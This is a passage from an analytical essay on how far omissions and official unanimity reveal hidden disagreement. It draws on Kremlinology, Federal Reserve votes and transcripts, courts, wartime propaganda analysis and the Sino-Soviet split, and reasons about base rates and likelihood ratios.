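People balk at the capital letter more often than at any other finding. *Pravda* had called Khrushchev *pervi sekretar*, "first secretary", and now called him *Pervi sekretar*. Rush concluded that the change magnified his authority, and admitted that the disproportion between the evidence and the conclusion "could hardly be greater". But a clue's value depends on how likely the clue would be if the conclusion were false, not on its size. A misprint would probably have disappeared within days. *Pravda* kept the capital, and Rush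 found the same change in the Central Committee's own announcements, which said it had elected Khrushchev "first secretary" in September 1953 and "First secretary" in February 1956. It is therefore hard to believe that the change was an accident. The letter alone doesn't show whether Khrushchev's colleagues resisted it.

### Could the study have failed?

Rush said his hypothesis would have been less credible if the Soviet press had treated Stalin's title the same way after his death as before, or if nobody had tampered with Khrushchev's title. Most people who interpret omissions offer less than this, but the first condition is harder to check than it looks.

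Later in the same article, Rush remarks that Soviet publications usually called Stalin "secretary" and not "general secretary". If so, omitting the longer title may have been normal while he was alive. An obituary might still be expected to list his highest offices, so its omission there could mean something. But the value of Rush's findings depends heavily on how often the press had used the full title before March 1953, and he gives no count. If newspapers had used it at random, on average once every six months, and nothing had changed, the probability of two and a half years without it would be about 0.7 per cent. If the average were once every two years, the probability would be about 29 per cent, and the gap would hardly be surprising.

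The findings also overlap, because if no newspaper mentioned the title between Stalin's death and the telegram, the obituaries in those newspapers could not have mentioned it either. Rush's deduction that the subject was "sensitive" did not specify what he should find, and he counted both the long silence and the first mention that broke it as signs of sensitivity. He accepted that a researcher using this method must expect to find something relevant, but "not necessarily the particular discovery which actually turns up". This is a sensible way to search an archive, but it is a lenient test of a theory because such different findings can count as support.

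Because the prediction is so loose, it matters how many places Rush searched. If each detail an analyst might examine has a one-in-five chance of looking odd for innocent reasons, an analyst who examines ten details will find at least five oddities about 3 per cent of the time, and one who examines twenty will find that many about 37 per cent of the time. Rush reported the five things he found but not how many places he searched without finding anything.

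His test was only partly independent of the telegram that prompted it. Most of the findings came from earlier publications, so the telegram cannot have caused them. But they mainly support the claim that the titles were sensitive, which would also be true if Stalin's heirs had all agreed to let his title lapse so that none of them could inherit it. Such an agreement would explain the silence of the obituaries and newspapers without any hidden disagreement.

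It would not easily explain why the press printed Holyoake's telegram or why *Kommunist* then revived the title. Rush's hypothesis fits both events better, but the telegram suggested the hypothesis, so he could not fairly use the telegram to test it. The main new evidence that somebody was pressing a claim to Stalin's title is therefore one mention in a party journal. The capital letter adds little unless Khrushchev's rivals opposed it.

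Rush thought that later events were in some ways a better test and had largely borne out his predictions. Khrushchev became premier in March 1958 while remaining party leader. Stalin and Malenkov had put the government title first when they held both positions, but Khrushchev put his party title first. Rush took this as a sign that Khrushchev wanted to keep the party apparatus supreme. By the time Rush's article appeared, Khrushchev had gained much of the power Rush thought he wanted, but he was still "First secretary" and had not gained the office of general secretary, which was part of the original hypothesis.

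Rush's RAND memorandum on the same subject, *Khrushchev and the Stalin Succession*, is dated March 1957, a year before Khrushchev became premier, so he had not simply fitted the whole analysis to the outcome. But according to RAND's summary, the memorandum concluded that political power had spread appreciably beyond the circle of top leaders. This is compatible with an ambitious Khrushchev, since a leader has more reason to send coded appeals to lower officials if they have some power, but it is not a forecast that he would take over the government, which is the conclusion later events supported.

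### The charge that such readings are arbitrary

A reviewer of Rush's book, *The Rise of Khrushchev*, charged in the spring 1958 issue of the same journal that reading politics into capital letters was arbitrary. According to the reviewer, Khrushchev had been "first secretary", then "First Secretary" and finally "First secretary", and Rush had supposedly read these changes as rises and falls in his political fortunes.

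Rush replied that the reviewer had misrepresented him. In the book, he had inferred only two rises in Khrushchev's power and no falls, and the form with two capitals had appeared only twice, a few days apart. He had ignored that form and kept the one that lasted and that the Central Committee later adopted. That is a reasonable rule, but he stated it after seeing the variations. Someone starting a new study should decide beforehand how often a change must recur, and in which publications, to count.

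The reviewer had also called the method "content analysis" and wanted to set its results beside inferences from other sources. Rush rejected this, arguing that nobody can draw a political conclusion from a symbol without already having some view of the political situation. He was right, but this creates a danger of counting the same evidence twice. If an analyst concludes that the capital letter magnified Khrushchev's authority partly *because* Khrushchev was known to be rising, the letter is weaker evidence of his rise than it seems.

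Rush proposed a procedure for resolving disagreements between analysts. He imagined a specialist who brings the telegram to a colleague in December 1955. The colleague thinks Khrushchev is only a spokesman for a collective leadership. His evidence is that Khrushchev's colleagues show him no special deference in front of Western officials and that Khrushchev lacks a dictator's bearing. Rush said the colleague may keep this view only if he has his own plausible explanation for the telegram and the other symbolic facts. Otherwise, he should be less confident in it.

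This asks too much of the sceptic, who can reply that editors sometimes print telegrams without checking them. Whether that explanation is plausible depends on how often it happens. Rush's article does not report how many other foreign messages gave a Soviet leader the wrong title, or how often the press corrected those messages or left them out. The two analysts would need those figures to argue about the likelihood ratio.

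The historian Robert Conquest admitted in 1962 that Kremlinology had attracted people who liked to build crackpot theories. In an essay republished in *The Kremlin Then, Zhongnanhai Now* (2018), he compared it with the search for Vinland, the part of North America where Norse settlers lived briefly around the year 1000. Some enthusiasts set out to prove that their favourite spot matches every clue, using local details that "could equally well prove anything". Conquest admired the others, who might be almost certain about one or two points and completely baffled by the rest. By this standard, Rush did well to name a result that would have weakened his case, but he reported no clue that did not fit.

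### Miller's premises for Chinese media

Analysts of the Chinese press inherited their assumptions from the study of German propaganda. Miller takes them from the wartime analyst Alexander George:

- The ruling elite uses the media as an instrument of policy.
- The media coordinate their reporting and commentary to reflect the regime's goals.
- The regime centrally controls and reviews all media and their content.

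George concluded that in such a system media decisions follow from political ones. An analyst can therefore infer what the leadership wants from what the media print. Miller says analysts used this method to detect the early tensions behind the Sino-Soviet split.

These premises support inferences about policy better than inferences about disagreement. If the leadership controlled every publication as a single body, readers would see its decisions but not the arguments behind them. Rush's theory requires looser control, because Khrushchev could place a telegram in the press for his own ends only if he had some control over it that his rivals did not share or could not block. Rush recognised this, noting that Stalin's subordinates used their limited access to publications against one another even in his last years. A press is therefore most useful for detecting hidden disputes when its editors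 print little by accident but do not all answer to the same leader. Miller is cautious on this point, writing that departures from the line may show a change of emphasis, signal a coming shift in the line or "possibly" reflect disagreement with it.

Miller then asks whether the premises survived the changes in Chinese media since the 1980s. Newspaper titles grew from 188 in 1980 to 1,906 in 2015, and book titles from about 22,000 to about 476,000. After the party cut subsidies, many publishers had to print what sold. Journalists gained professional training and developed their own ideals. Specialists also began to argue in print about foreign policy, on which the party had earlier insisted on a show of unanimity.

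She concludes that the premises still hold. Commercial publishing grew alongside the party's institutional newspapers but left their political role largely unchanged, and broadcast news still follows the leadership's agenda. Commercial editors have to avoid anything that would get a publication banned. Journalists may dislike acting as the party's mouthpiece, but they depend on the authorities for their professional standing. She adds that although Soviet media opened up much further under Gorbachev, the American monitoring service's analysts decided in 1991 that the traditional techniques still worked with some adjustments.

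Miller's evidence supports the first two premises, at least for the party's own outlets, better than it supports the third. By her account, the regime has relaxed its control over some publications but can still intervene when they go too far, which is weaker than central control and review of *all* media. Under the old premise, an analyst could treat a strange sentence in almost any Chinese publication as the result of a political decision, but now the analyst first has to know what kind of publication it is. The *Global Times*, for example, belongs to the publishers of *People's Daily*, but Miller uses it as her main example of publications whose value to analysts is debatable, many of which are sensational and written mainly to sell.

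Analysts also need a new baseline for reading published arguments among specialists. When the press was united on foreign policy, an article that contradicted the official view might have indicated a dispute among the leaders. Such articles have been common since the mid-1990s, and Miller suggests that many may be closer to opinion pieces in US newspapers, with no particular political importance until a leader takes up their ideas.

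## How much disagreement official unanimity usually hides

An analyst can use past publications to count how often an institution drops a phrase, but not how often its members disagree. The best figures for the base rate of disagreement come from institutions that open their internal records years later.

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve, publishes an unusually full record of its meetings. The Fed's governors in Washington and the presidents of its twelve regional banks, nineteen officials in all, take part in the discussions, but only twelve vote at any one time. The Committee issues a statement at the end of each meeting, edited minutes three weeks later and a verbatim transcript after about five years, so researchers can eventually compare what members said with how they voted.

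### What members said and how they voted

Ellen Meade's *The FOMC* (2005) compares the interest rates that voters argued for with the votes they cast from 1989 to 1997, when Alan Greenspan was chairman. At each meeting, participants first described the state of the economy. Greenspan then proposed an interest rate, the others responded, and the members voted. Meade noted whether the rate each participant argued for in response matched Greenspan's proposal. Among voters, 11.8 per cent of stated preferences differed from the proposal, but only 7.5 per cent of votes were dissents.

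Readers will often see a much higher figure. The article originally reported disagreement rates of 28 per cent for voters and 34 per cent for non-voters, but Meade published a corrected table after two other economists alerted her to an error. The abstract of *The FOMC* still gives a figure "on the order of 30 percent".

The corrected figures imply about 86 stated disagreements and 55 dissents. If everyone who dissented had also stated their disagreement, about 31 of the remaining 677 votes, or 4.6 per cent, came from people who had just argued for a different rate. On a committee of ten, if each member independently has a 4.6 per cent chance of voting for a rate they argued against, about 37 per cent of unanimous votes will include at least one such member.

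Between 1983 and 1999, Committee members argued about the "bias" as well as the rate. The bias was the Committee's agreed wording on whether the next change in rates was more likely to be up or down. An earlier paper, Meade (2002), in *Central Bank Decisions*, covers both decisions at forty meetings from 1992 to 1996. Only 293 of 421 votes came from members who had agreed with Greenspan on both. Meade described this as a voiced dissent rate of 30 per cent, but thought it probably overstated the real disagreement. In her figures, about 44 voters objected to the interest rate and another 54 only to the bias, which makes 23 per cent. The remaining 30 or so had probably just not given a view on one of the two.

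| Fed officials, excluding the chairman | Disagreed in discussion | Dissented in the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Voters on the rate, 1992–96 | 10.5% | 6.7% |
| Voters on the rate, 1989–97 | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| Non-voters on the rate, 1989–97 | 19.3% | Had no vote |
| Voters on the bias, 1989–97 | 19.1% | No separate vote |

If each voter disagreed 23 per cent of the time and 10.5 voters attended the average meeting, someone would have objected to the rate or the bias at about 94 per cent of meetings. This estimate is a little high because it again assumes that members disagree independently. On the same assumption, the overall dissent rate of 6.3 per cent under Greenspan would have produced at least one dissent at half of his meetings, compared with the actual 42 per cent.

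Meade's coding probably makes the disagreement look smaller than it was. In the earlier paper she counted the few participants who said nothing about the rate as agreeing with it. She also measured disagreement with a proposal that Greenspan had framed after hearing the first round, and the Committee adopted his rate at all forty meetings. Lael Brainard, a former vice chair of the Fed's board, told Michigan Public (2026) that later chairs used to phone her and other members before a meeting to find out how they were likely to vote.

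The figure for non-voters may be higher because regional presidents disagree more than governors do, rather than because people speak more freely when they don't have to vote. Governors always vote, so every non-voter is a president. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, control for this by comparing the same presidents in years when they vote and years when they don't. They find no difference in how much a president disagrees, though they warn that their test could have missed a modest one. They also measure disagreement differently, by scoring the language members use.

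### How little a vote in favour reveals

In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023) studied the transcripts of 268 meetings between 1966 and 1990. At least two research assistants read each transcript, a third resolved discrepancies, and the economists made the final classification of what each participant wanted and why. Voting members dissented 8 per cent of the time. A member whose preferred rate was one percentage point from the Committee's average preference was only about 6 percentage points more likely to dissent than a member who shared the average view. That gap is four times the quarter-point by which the Committee now usually moves rates.

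This makes it possible to estimate a likelihood ratio for a vote in favour. Suppose a member who shares the average view has a 5 per cent chance of dissenting, so a member a full point away has an 11 per cent chance. The probability of a vote in favour is then 0.89 for the distant member and 0.95 for the other, a ratio of 0.94. If an outsider thought there was a 30 per cent chance that a member was a full point away, seeing that member vote with the majority would be reason to lower the estimate only to 29 per cent. Mistakes in classifying members' preferences would tend to hide part of the true effect, so the vote may be somewhat more informative than this, but it would still be weak evidence of agreement.

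Dissent depended more on who chaired the Committee than on how far a member was from its average. Members were about 5 percentage points more likely to dissent under Paul Volcker or Greenspan than under William McChesney Martin, and almost 12 points more likely under William Miller. The number of dissents may therefore change because members dissent more or less freely, even if they disagree as much as before.

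### Minutes compared with transcripts

Outsiders can use the minutes as well as the vote, since the minutes describe the range of views without naming who held them. *How Much Information Do Monetary Policy Committees Disclose?* (Apel, Blix Grimaldi and Hull, 2022) compares minutes with transcripts to see whether the minutes omit information that would help predict future decisions. According to Ortiz and Rodrigo, who cite the study, the minutes contain much of the information in the transcripts. However, they leave out some useful information. Fischer, McCaughrin and colleagues (2023) estimate that investors could have forecast interest rates substantially better if the transcripts and confidential staff papers had been published immediately, though much of that improvement could come from the staff's analysis rather than from signs of disagreement.

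Ortiz and Rodrigo tested whether disagreement that appears in the minutes but not in the vote helps forecast the economy. They used two other researchers' index, which scores how closely the language of the minutes resembles that of formal dissents. Adding the index to a forecasting model with 123 economic and financial series reduced the model's errors in predicting US growth by 4.1 per cent. They had chosen this test in advance, which makes a lucky result less likely. The Committee's published growth projections and its stated view of the risks did not improve the forecasts.

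Disagreement scores from the transcripts did not improve the growth forecasts, although the index from the minutes did over the same period. If the index measured only how much people had argued in the room, the transcripts should have worked at least as well. It may instead reflect which disagreements the drafters of the minutes thought worth recording. The index helps forecast growth, but that does not prove it measures disagreement accurately.

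The transcripts are less trustworthy once members expected them to be published. In late 1993 Greenspan told Congress that the Fed taped its meetings, and the Fed agreed to publish transcripts after five years. Meade found that the official dissent rate fell from 8.9 per cent between August 1987 and the end of 1993 to 3.6 per cent afterwards. Howes and colleagues left out the years after 1990 because they believed that publication had changed what members were willing to say. The most trustworthy transcripts, from members who did not expect anyone to read them, are therefore more than 35 years old.

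### The dissents of 2025 and 2026

Under Jerome Powell, the Committee voted unanimously from July 2022 to September 2024, according to EconReporter (2026), in *Powell Hands Warsh a Dissent Surge, But Not Really a Divided Fed*. The votes since then have looked very different:

| Meeting | Decision | Votes against | What the dissenters wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Quarter-point cut | 3 | A larger cut (1), no cut (2) |
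| April 2026 | No change | 4 | An immediate cut (1), no hint of future cuts (3) |
| July 2026 | No change | 3 | A quarter-point rise |
| September 2026 | Quarter-point rise | 0 | |
| October 2026 | No change | 2 | A quarter-point rise |

Semafor's *The US Fed delivers a third consecutive interest rate cut* (2025) reported that three members voted against the December cut, the first time in six years that so many had dissented. But the vote understated the opposition. Bloomberg's *‘Silent Dissents’ Reveal Growing Fed Resistance to Powell’s Cuts* (2025) describes a much larger group of regional presidents who had no vote that year but signalled that they opposed the cut. April's four dissents, at Powell's last meeting as chair, were the most since 1992, according to Daily Sabah's *US Fed holds rates steady again, signals possible cuts amid rare dissent*.

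EconReporter argues from the minutes that officials sometimes disagreed more during the years of unanimous votes before 2024 than they did in April 2026. If so, the split votes since then mainly reflect a greater willingness to vote against the chair. In a draft dated February 2026, Howes and colleagues predicted more dissents against a chair who is about to leave, because he can no longer punish dissenters. The April meeting fits that prediction, but the economists already knew about December's dissents, and a war and rising inflation also gave members reasons to disagree.

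The next chair, Kevin Warsh, had been in office only two months when three members dissented in July. He told reporters that he had hoped for a "good family fight", as quoted in Financial Express' *US Fed keeps rates unchanged, but with 3 dissents*. Members probably find it easier to dissent under a chair who talks like this.

The three July dissenters had wanted a quarter-point rise, and in September they got one. That is a simpler explanation for their support than Warsh having silenced his critics, which the vote counts alone might suggest. At the same meeting the Committee dropped a phrase that had blamed high inflation on "supply shocks". The Straits Times' *US Fed hikes rates, sees more tightening in search of ‘timelier’ drop* connects the change with a concern among policymakers, including Warsh, that price rises had become too broad. If that is correct, the omission reflects a disagreement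 that was settled rather than suppressed. But Beth Hammack, one of the July dissenters, voted against the chair again in October, according to Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision*.

### Why members agree to speak with one voice

*GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (2024) describes a strong norm at the Fed that members dissent only if they feel very strongly that the decision is wrong. In 1998 remarks collected by the research firm Wrightson, Laurence Meyer, then a governor, said it was "quite common" for members to differ and still vote unanimously, for example when they disagreed about timing but not principle. A unanimous vote therefore means that every member found the decision tolerable, and it doesn't mislead people who know the custom.

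Meade suggests several motives for keeping to the custom. Members may fear that frequent dissents would weaken the Fed. They may feel they should support the chairman when they can, because he has to defend the decision before Congress. And since the Committee meets eight times a year, a member who loses an argument can hope it will influence the next decision.

Dissenters may also lose influence. Howes and colleagues measured how closely the Committee's decisions followed each member's preferences. The connection was about a third weaker for members who had dissented at least once in the previous four meetings. The economists favour the explanation that chairs punish dissent, but they also suggest that members may dissent when they can already see the Committee moving away from them, in which case they would have lost influence anyway. The data do not show which explanation is right, but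 either would give a member who still hopes to win a reason to vote yes.

Members can also trade their votes for wording. Other researchers whom Meade cites concluded that the bias helped to produce consensus, because a member who disliked the current rate could accept it in exchange for a hint about the next one. Some of the disagreement then shows in the text. The same kind of bargaining failed in April 2026, when three members accepted the interest rate but voted against the hint of future cuts. Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026) traces the hint to the words "additional adjustments" in the statement. A phrase about future intentions may reveal more about disagreement inside a committee than the decision itself.

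Institutions that do the same job can have different customs about formal dissent. At the Bank of England, where members are individually accountable for their votes, Meade found a dissent rate of 16.6 per cent, against 7.8 per cent at the Fed over a longer period. Only a third of the Bank's meetings ended in a unanimous vote. Unanimity at the Bank is stronger evidence of agreement than unanimity at the Fed, because Bank members who disagree are more likely to vote against the decision.

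### Courts that publish one opinion

Courts can hide much more disagreement than the Fed does. Meade cites a study by Epstein, Segal and Spaeth, who found that the dissent rate on the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s was 40 per cent in the justices' private conference votes and 9 per cent in the published decisions. Not all of the difference was necessarily suppressed disagreement, since some justices may have changed their minds before publication.

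The Italian Constitutional Court publishes no dissents. Its fifteen judges deliberate in secret and issue a single judgment. For each case, the court's president appoints a reporting judge, who presents the case to the others and normally writes the judgment. The published text names both the reporting judge and the judgment's author. When the two differ, scholars commonly take this as a sign that the reporting judge disagreed with the majority.

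A judge may also hand over the writing because of illness, overwork or the approaching end of a term, or because they accept the result and object only to the reasoning. A scholar can test some of these explanations by checking whether the judge was writing other judgments in the same weeks, which would make illness unlikely. But because the deliberations stay secret, nobody can check the indicator against a transcript, as Meade could with the Fed's votes. The indicator also misses cases where a judge loses the argument but writes the judgment anyway, and any disagreement among the other fourteen judges.

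The replacement of a reporting judge is useful mainly as evidence about that particular judge, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each judge has a 10 per cent chance of disagreeing with a judgment, a reporting judge who disagrees gives up the writing half the time, and other causes lead to a replacement in 1 per cent of cases. Replacements then occur in about 6 per cent of judgments. A replacement raises the probability that the original reporting judge disagreed from 10 to 85 per cent, while the probability that at least one judge on the court disagreed rises from 79 to about 97 per cent.

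### What to ask when somebody always disagrees

On a committee of any size, someone nearly always disagreed, so a reader who can infer only this from an omission has learned almost nothing. More useful questions are what the disagreement was about, how strong it was, who held the minority view and whether the others heard it.

The Fed's transcripts show what members disagreed about and whether their colleagues heard them, which the votes cannot show. Howes and colleagues found that members mostly shared the same short-term forecasts but had different beliefs about how the economy works. Some thought that higher interest rates would mainly reduce inflation, while others expected them mainly to reduce output and employment. The members in Meade's figures had stated their objections directly to the chairman before they voted. Most of the disagreement that the Fed's unanimous votes conceal is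 therefore not suppressed in the full sense, since colleagues heard it and outvoted it, and the minutes often publish it without names.

The Fed's percentages do not carry over directly to companies. A Fed governor or regional president has an independent position and a recognised right to dissent in public. An employee who objects to a product release usually has neither, and her employer can dismiss her. A given disagreement is therefore less likely to reach a company's publications than the Fed's. It is harder to say whether companies have more disagreement to begin with. Employees choose where to work, and unhappy ones can leave, which should make those who remain more alike. Interest rates also move in small steps, so two Fed officials can easily differ by a quarter of a point, whereas the decision to release a product is often yes or no.

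The chance that someone objected also rises with the number of people involved. If a hundred people at a company review a release and each has a 3 per cent chance of objecting, the probability of at least one objection is 95 per cent. The claim that a senior reviewer objected in writing to a particular safety decision, and that managers overruled the objection and left it out of the published account, has a much lower base rate. Data from the Fed and the courts can't supply that rate, so a reader who makes such a claim about a company has to estimate it from cases in which a company's own records became public.

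## How often such readings have proved right

The fullest test of such readings is in Alexander George's *Propaganda Analysis* (1959). George had worked in the American monitoring service's wartime German section, and he compared its inferences about the German leadership's expectations and plans with captured documents, particularly the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. According to the CIA memorandum of 1988, he concluded that 81 per cent of the inferences were accurate.

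### George's test

*Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a CIA review of the book, describes twenty case studies. In each, George reconstructed how the analysts had reasoned about a question, then looked for the answer in the historical record. He counted an inference towards the percentage only if he could score it against that record.

An earlier article, George (1956), in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis*, cites the evidence behind several of these checks:

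| Question | What the later record contained |
|---|---|
| Would Germany launch another great offensive against Russia in 1943? | Hitler's order of 13 March spoke only of taking the initiative in certain sectors, and the July attack at Kursk was limited |
| Would Germany copy Japan and execute captured airmen? | Goebbels wrote on 10 May 1943 that Hitler had no intention of doing so |
| Why had German broadcasts to Brazil changed? | In May 1942 Hitler authorised a U-boat attack in Brazilian waters, but no document connected the broadcasts with it |
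| Did Germany really have a new weapon for "retaliation", and when would it be ready? | Goebbels wrote in September 1943 that air raids had delayed preparations by four to eight weeks |

The evidence is much better for some of these readings than for others. Goebbels explicitly recorded the decision about the airmen, whereas the Brazilian case depends on timing. The propaganda analysts judged the eastern offensive better than some of their colleagues with secret sources. In late May 1943, Eisenhower's chief of staff returned from Washington with the appraisal that Germany was about to attack Russia on a "monstrous" scale.

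British analysts, rather than George's section, had the main success in assessing the new German weapon. Some senior Allied officers suspected that the launching sites in northern France were a hoax. The British ruled out a bluff because they assumed that Goebbels would not deliberately mislead the German people about such a weapon. They estimated when it would be ready by reasoning that he would not promise retaliation more than about three months ahead. According to the CIA review, the Americans did less well on this question.

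### From content back to policy

In George's model, a government's situation shapes its leaders' estimates and expectations, and these shape their policy. The policy sets a goal for the propagandists, who choose techniques to achieve it and produce what the public reads and hears. An analyst sees only that content and has to work backwards, asking which goal would explain it, and which policy, expectation or circumstance would explain the goal.

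Goebbels's diary records three links of this chain in the case of the airmen:

1. **Policy:** Hitler did not intend to court-martial and execute airmen shot down over Germany.
2. **Goal:** Goebbels did not want the German public to think that Germany should do so.
3. **Content:** The German press could mention the strong language coming from Japan and Italy, but could not suggest that Germany follow their example.

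An analyst in Washington could see only the third link, in which the press reported the threats but did not draw the obvious conclusion for Germany. Germany might have planned no executions, or it might have been planning them in secret. The analyst would choose between these explanations by imagining each plan and asking what propaganda it would have required.

George distinguished actions that would shock the home public, such as treason trials of members of the elite, from welcome ones, such as a victory or a new offensive. Leaders who plan something shocking have a reason to prepare the public for it, so a lack of preparation is some evidence that they have no such plan. It is much weaker evidence against a welcome offensive, because keeping it secret does them little harm at home.

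George called this way of reasoning the indirect method. Earlier analysts had hoped to predict German moves by finding one regular relationship between propaganda and action. The indirect method requires more knowledge of the leadership, and analysts using it have more chances to go wrong because each link in the reasoning can have several explanations.

### What the 81 per cent leaves out

In 1942 the American analysts were looking for signs of where the Germans expected an Allied landing. Nobody had briefed them to look for German concern about North Africa, where the Allies landed that November, so they kept looking for concern about the English Channel and northern Europe. The British analysts had known what to look for. A percentage of correct inferences cannot properly measure this kind of failure, because it leaves out the inferences that nobody thought to make.

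It also leaves out the inferences that George could not score. Doob, in *Goebbels' Principles of Propaganda*, says that the diary's surviving manuscript covers January 1942 to December 1943 "with many gaps", and that the published translation, which George cites, contains about 30 per cent of it. If George could score only half the inferences, and the analysts were right about half of the rest, their overall accuracy would have been about 66 per cent.

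George was also judging his own section's work. This helped him reconstruct the reasoning, but it gave him a reason to score vague inferences generously, and he already knew how the war had turned out. An independent scorer would have been a useful check, as would a comparison with the predictions of someone who knew the military situation but had read no propaganda, because a prediction that nothing dramatic will happen next week is usually right.

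George's result provides little evidence about how well analysts can detect dissent, mainly because most of the inferences concerned German expectations and plans, which propaganda can reveal even if nobody disagrees with them.

Even if the accuracy did carry over, the share of reported disputes that were real would depend on how many institutions were hiding a dispute of the relevant kind. Suppose a reader detects 81 per cent of hidden disputes and wrongly reports a dispute at 19 per cent of the institutions that have none. If half of all institutions are hiding one, 81 per cent of the reader's reports will be correct. If one in ten is, only 32 per cent will be correct.

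According to the CIA review, George cautiously concluded that propaganda analysis could become an objective tool for certain kinds of inference and that its techniques could improve. When the CIA memorandum appeared almost thirty years later, nobody had published a comparable study of the analysts who covered other countries during the war.

### The Sino-Soviet split

The best case of analysts inferring a disagreement from publications is the break between the Soviet Union and Communist China. The two countries signed an alliance in February 1950, and senior American officials saw them as a single bloc for most of the following decade. Ford's *Calling the Sino-Soviet Split* describes how a minority of CIA officers, including Ford, came to think otherwise.

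In April 1952, while Chinese troops were fighting in Korea with Soviet help, analysts at the monitoring service and the CIA's Foreign Documents Division compared the two countries' propaganda. They found differences over Soviet aid to the Chinese war effort and over China's status in the communist world. A longer study in 1953 noted that the Soviet response had been remarkably cool when Chinese writers claimed in June 1951 that Mao had made a new contribution to Marxist-Leninist theory and that it applied to colonial countries generally. The study called the tensions "latent" but vital, and suggested that any worsening of relations might appear first in conflicting statements about theory.

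By 1954 the analysts were more definite. A study in May pointed out that China had been systematically building up Mao's standing as a theorist since Stalin's death. In November the monitoring service used the word "conflict" for the first time. Its analysts thought the propaganda was evidence of long-standing differences over how fast China should industrialise and how far Moscow should support it against the West in Asia.

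The most striking omission came in 1958, when high-level Soviet officials completely ignored the new rural communes that China's leaders were presenting as a momentous event in world history. Richard Shryock, who worked on the CIA's national estimates, pointed out the contrast in a memorandum that November and concluded that the Chinese, intentionally or not, had started something "too big to be long ignored".

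Moscow's silence about the communes was surprising, because an ally would normally have offered congratulations. But disagreement was not the only possible cause. CIA studies the following year found that Moscow had not known about the programme when it began, and Soviet officials may at first have had no agreed opinion to publish. The same studies also described sharp Soviet criticism of the communes, however, which ignorance could not explain.

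The analysts had an advantage here that readers of a single institution's publications lack. Moscow and Beijing each controlled their own press, so the disagreement appeared as a difference between two sets of publications, and analysts could see from Chinese newspapers what Moscow was leaving out.

The analysts also drew on their knowledge of Chinese-Russian history, which Ford says did most to convince them. They knew that Russia had taken large territories from China, and that Moscow had pushed the young Chinese party into disastrous urban uprisings and then given more military help to its Nationalist enemies. They therefore started with a higher estimate of the chance of a quarrel than colleagues who had mainly studied communist theory. If, for example, a Soviet silence is four times as likely when there is a serious quarrel as when there is none, an analyst who starts at 40 per cent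 should move to 73 per cent. One who starts at 5 per cent should move only to 17 per cent, even if both agree on how to read the silence.

### What the letters added

Observers still disagreed about the press evidence in 1960. That April the Chinese journal *Red Flag* published "Long Live Leninism", an attack that criticised only Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, by name. Many observers doubted that it showed a new low in China's relations with Moscow. Bo Yibo, a senior Chinese official, confirmed in his memoirs years later that the Soviet Union was the target.

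A national intelligence estimate of August 1960 acknowledged a "sharp increase in discord" but predicted that, for the next five years, the forces holding the alliance together would remain stronger than those dividing it. Ford had written the first draft, and more senior officials had insisted on weakening its judgments. An outsider reading the finished estimate would have seen a moderate consensus and missed the fierce internal argument. CIA's *The Caesar, Polo, and Esau Papers*, a guide to the agency's declassified studies of the communist powers, quotes a former official who called the opposition to those who argued that there was a split "furious". One analyst who refused to recant received a poor performance report and left his office.

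In the next estimate, dated 6 December 1960, analysts instead judged that any real resolution of the fundamental differences was unlikely. By then they knew that Moscow had abruptly ordered its experts to leave China in July, and that Soviet and Chinese delegates had clashed bitterly at international communist meetings. Most importantly, American and friendly intelligence services had obtained copies of many of the angry letters the two sides had distributed. The new material included Khrushchev's denunciation of the Chinese as Trotskyites and "madmen" who wanted war.

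The monitoring service's analysts had established from the press that the two parties differed, what they differed about and that the differences were growing. The CIA guide points out that they did this without any classified evidence. The secret documents showed that the two sides were quarrelling openly with each other and acknowledged that their relationship was badly damaged. Both were much harder to infer from articles in which each side criticised third parties or cited historical precedents.

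Even with the letters, it was unclear where the quarrel would lead. In February 1962 another estimate put the chances of avoiding a split that year at no better than even. President Kennedy asked three ambassadors with long experience of Soviet affairs to comment, and they replied in May. George Kennan expected relations to ease somewhat, because continued confrontation with the West would leave the two powers little choice but to "repress their differences and carry on". Charles Bohlen was inclined to agree but saw no sign that they were adjusting the basic elements of the dispute, which rather weakened Kennan's forecast. Llewellyn Thompson thought the estimate somewhat exaggerated the likelihood of a break.

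Kennan accepted that there were differences but questioned whether they would lead to a rupture. By 1963 the estrangement was plain to the public. He had reasoned sensibly from the two powers' shared interest in opposing the West, but gave it too much weight.

Ford's account deserves some of the same caution as George's study, because he too was describing a success he had taken part in. It also covers only one case, which people remember because the analysts were right.

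### Golitsyn's objection

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected to the West in 1961, claimed that Moscow and Beijing had faked the split to deceive their enemies. He convinced James Angleton, the head of the CIA's counterintelligence staff, and a few officers held this view for some years after 1963. Vice-President Nixon had already asked in December 1959 whether Khrushchev might be trying to create the appearance of a dispute.

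It was reasonable to ask whether the two governments were staging their quarrel, since they would have published much the same attacks if it were real. Even the letters might have been part of the deception, because governments staging a quarrel would want Western intelligence to obtain them.

The later record includes conversations that had no Western audience. In 1956 Mao complained to Pavel Yudin, the Soviet ambassador in Beijing, that Stalin had refused to meet him for a time during his 1950 stay in Moscow. In July 1958 he told Yudin that the Russians had "never had faith in the Chinese people". Chinese minutes of a talk with Yugoslav communists in September 1956 contain similar complaints about Stalin. If the two governments were faking the quarrel to deceive the West, Mao had little reason to keep up the pretence in private with the Soviet ambassador. These complaints also appear in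 both Soviet and Chinese records, so it is less likely that one side invented them later.

The border fighting of 1969 is stronger evidence that the public dispute of the 1960s was real than the private grievances of 1956, which do not prove it by themselves. Between March and May 1969, Soviet and Chinese forces fought nine series of armed clashes in which men died. The split also gave the United States an opening to China, which Nixon and Henry Kissinger used against Soviet interests. If a defender of Golitsyn replied that the deception was worth even these losses, it would be hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

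### He Weidong's absences

In a more recent case from China, outside observers were right that there was trouble but could not identify its cause. General He Weidong sat on the Politburo and was a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. After the annual session of the legislature in March 2025, he stopped appearing at events that men of his rank normally attend, and observers suspected a purge. On 17 October the defence ministry announced that the party had expelled him and eight other senior officers.

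General He missed four events in a row, which was much stronger evidence than Beria's single missed opera. If other engagements keep a general away from one event in five, and each absence is independent of the others, he will miss four in a row only about once in 600 times. But illness could have caused all four absences, so the repetition could rule out a busy schedule more easily than it could rule out poor health.

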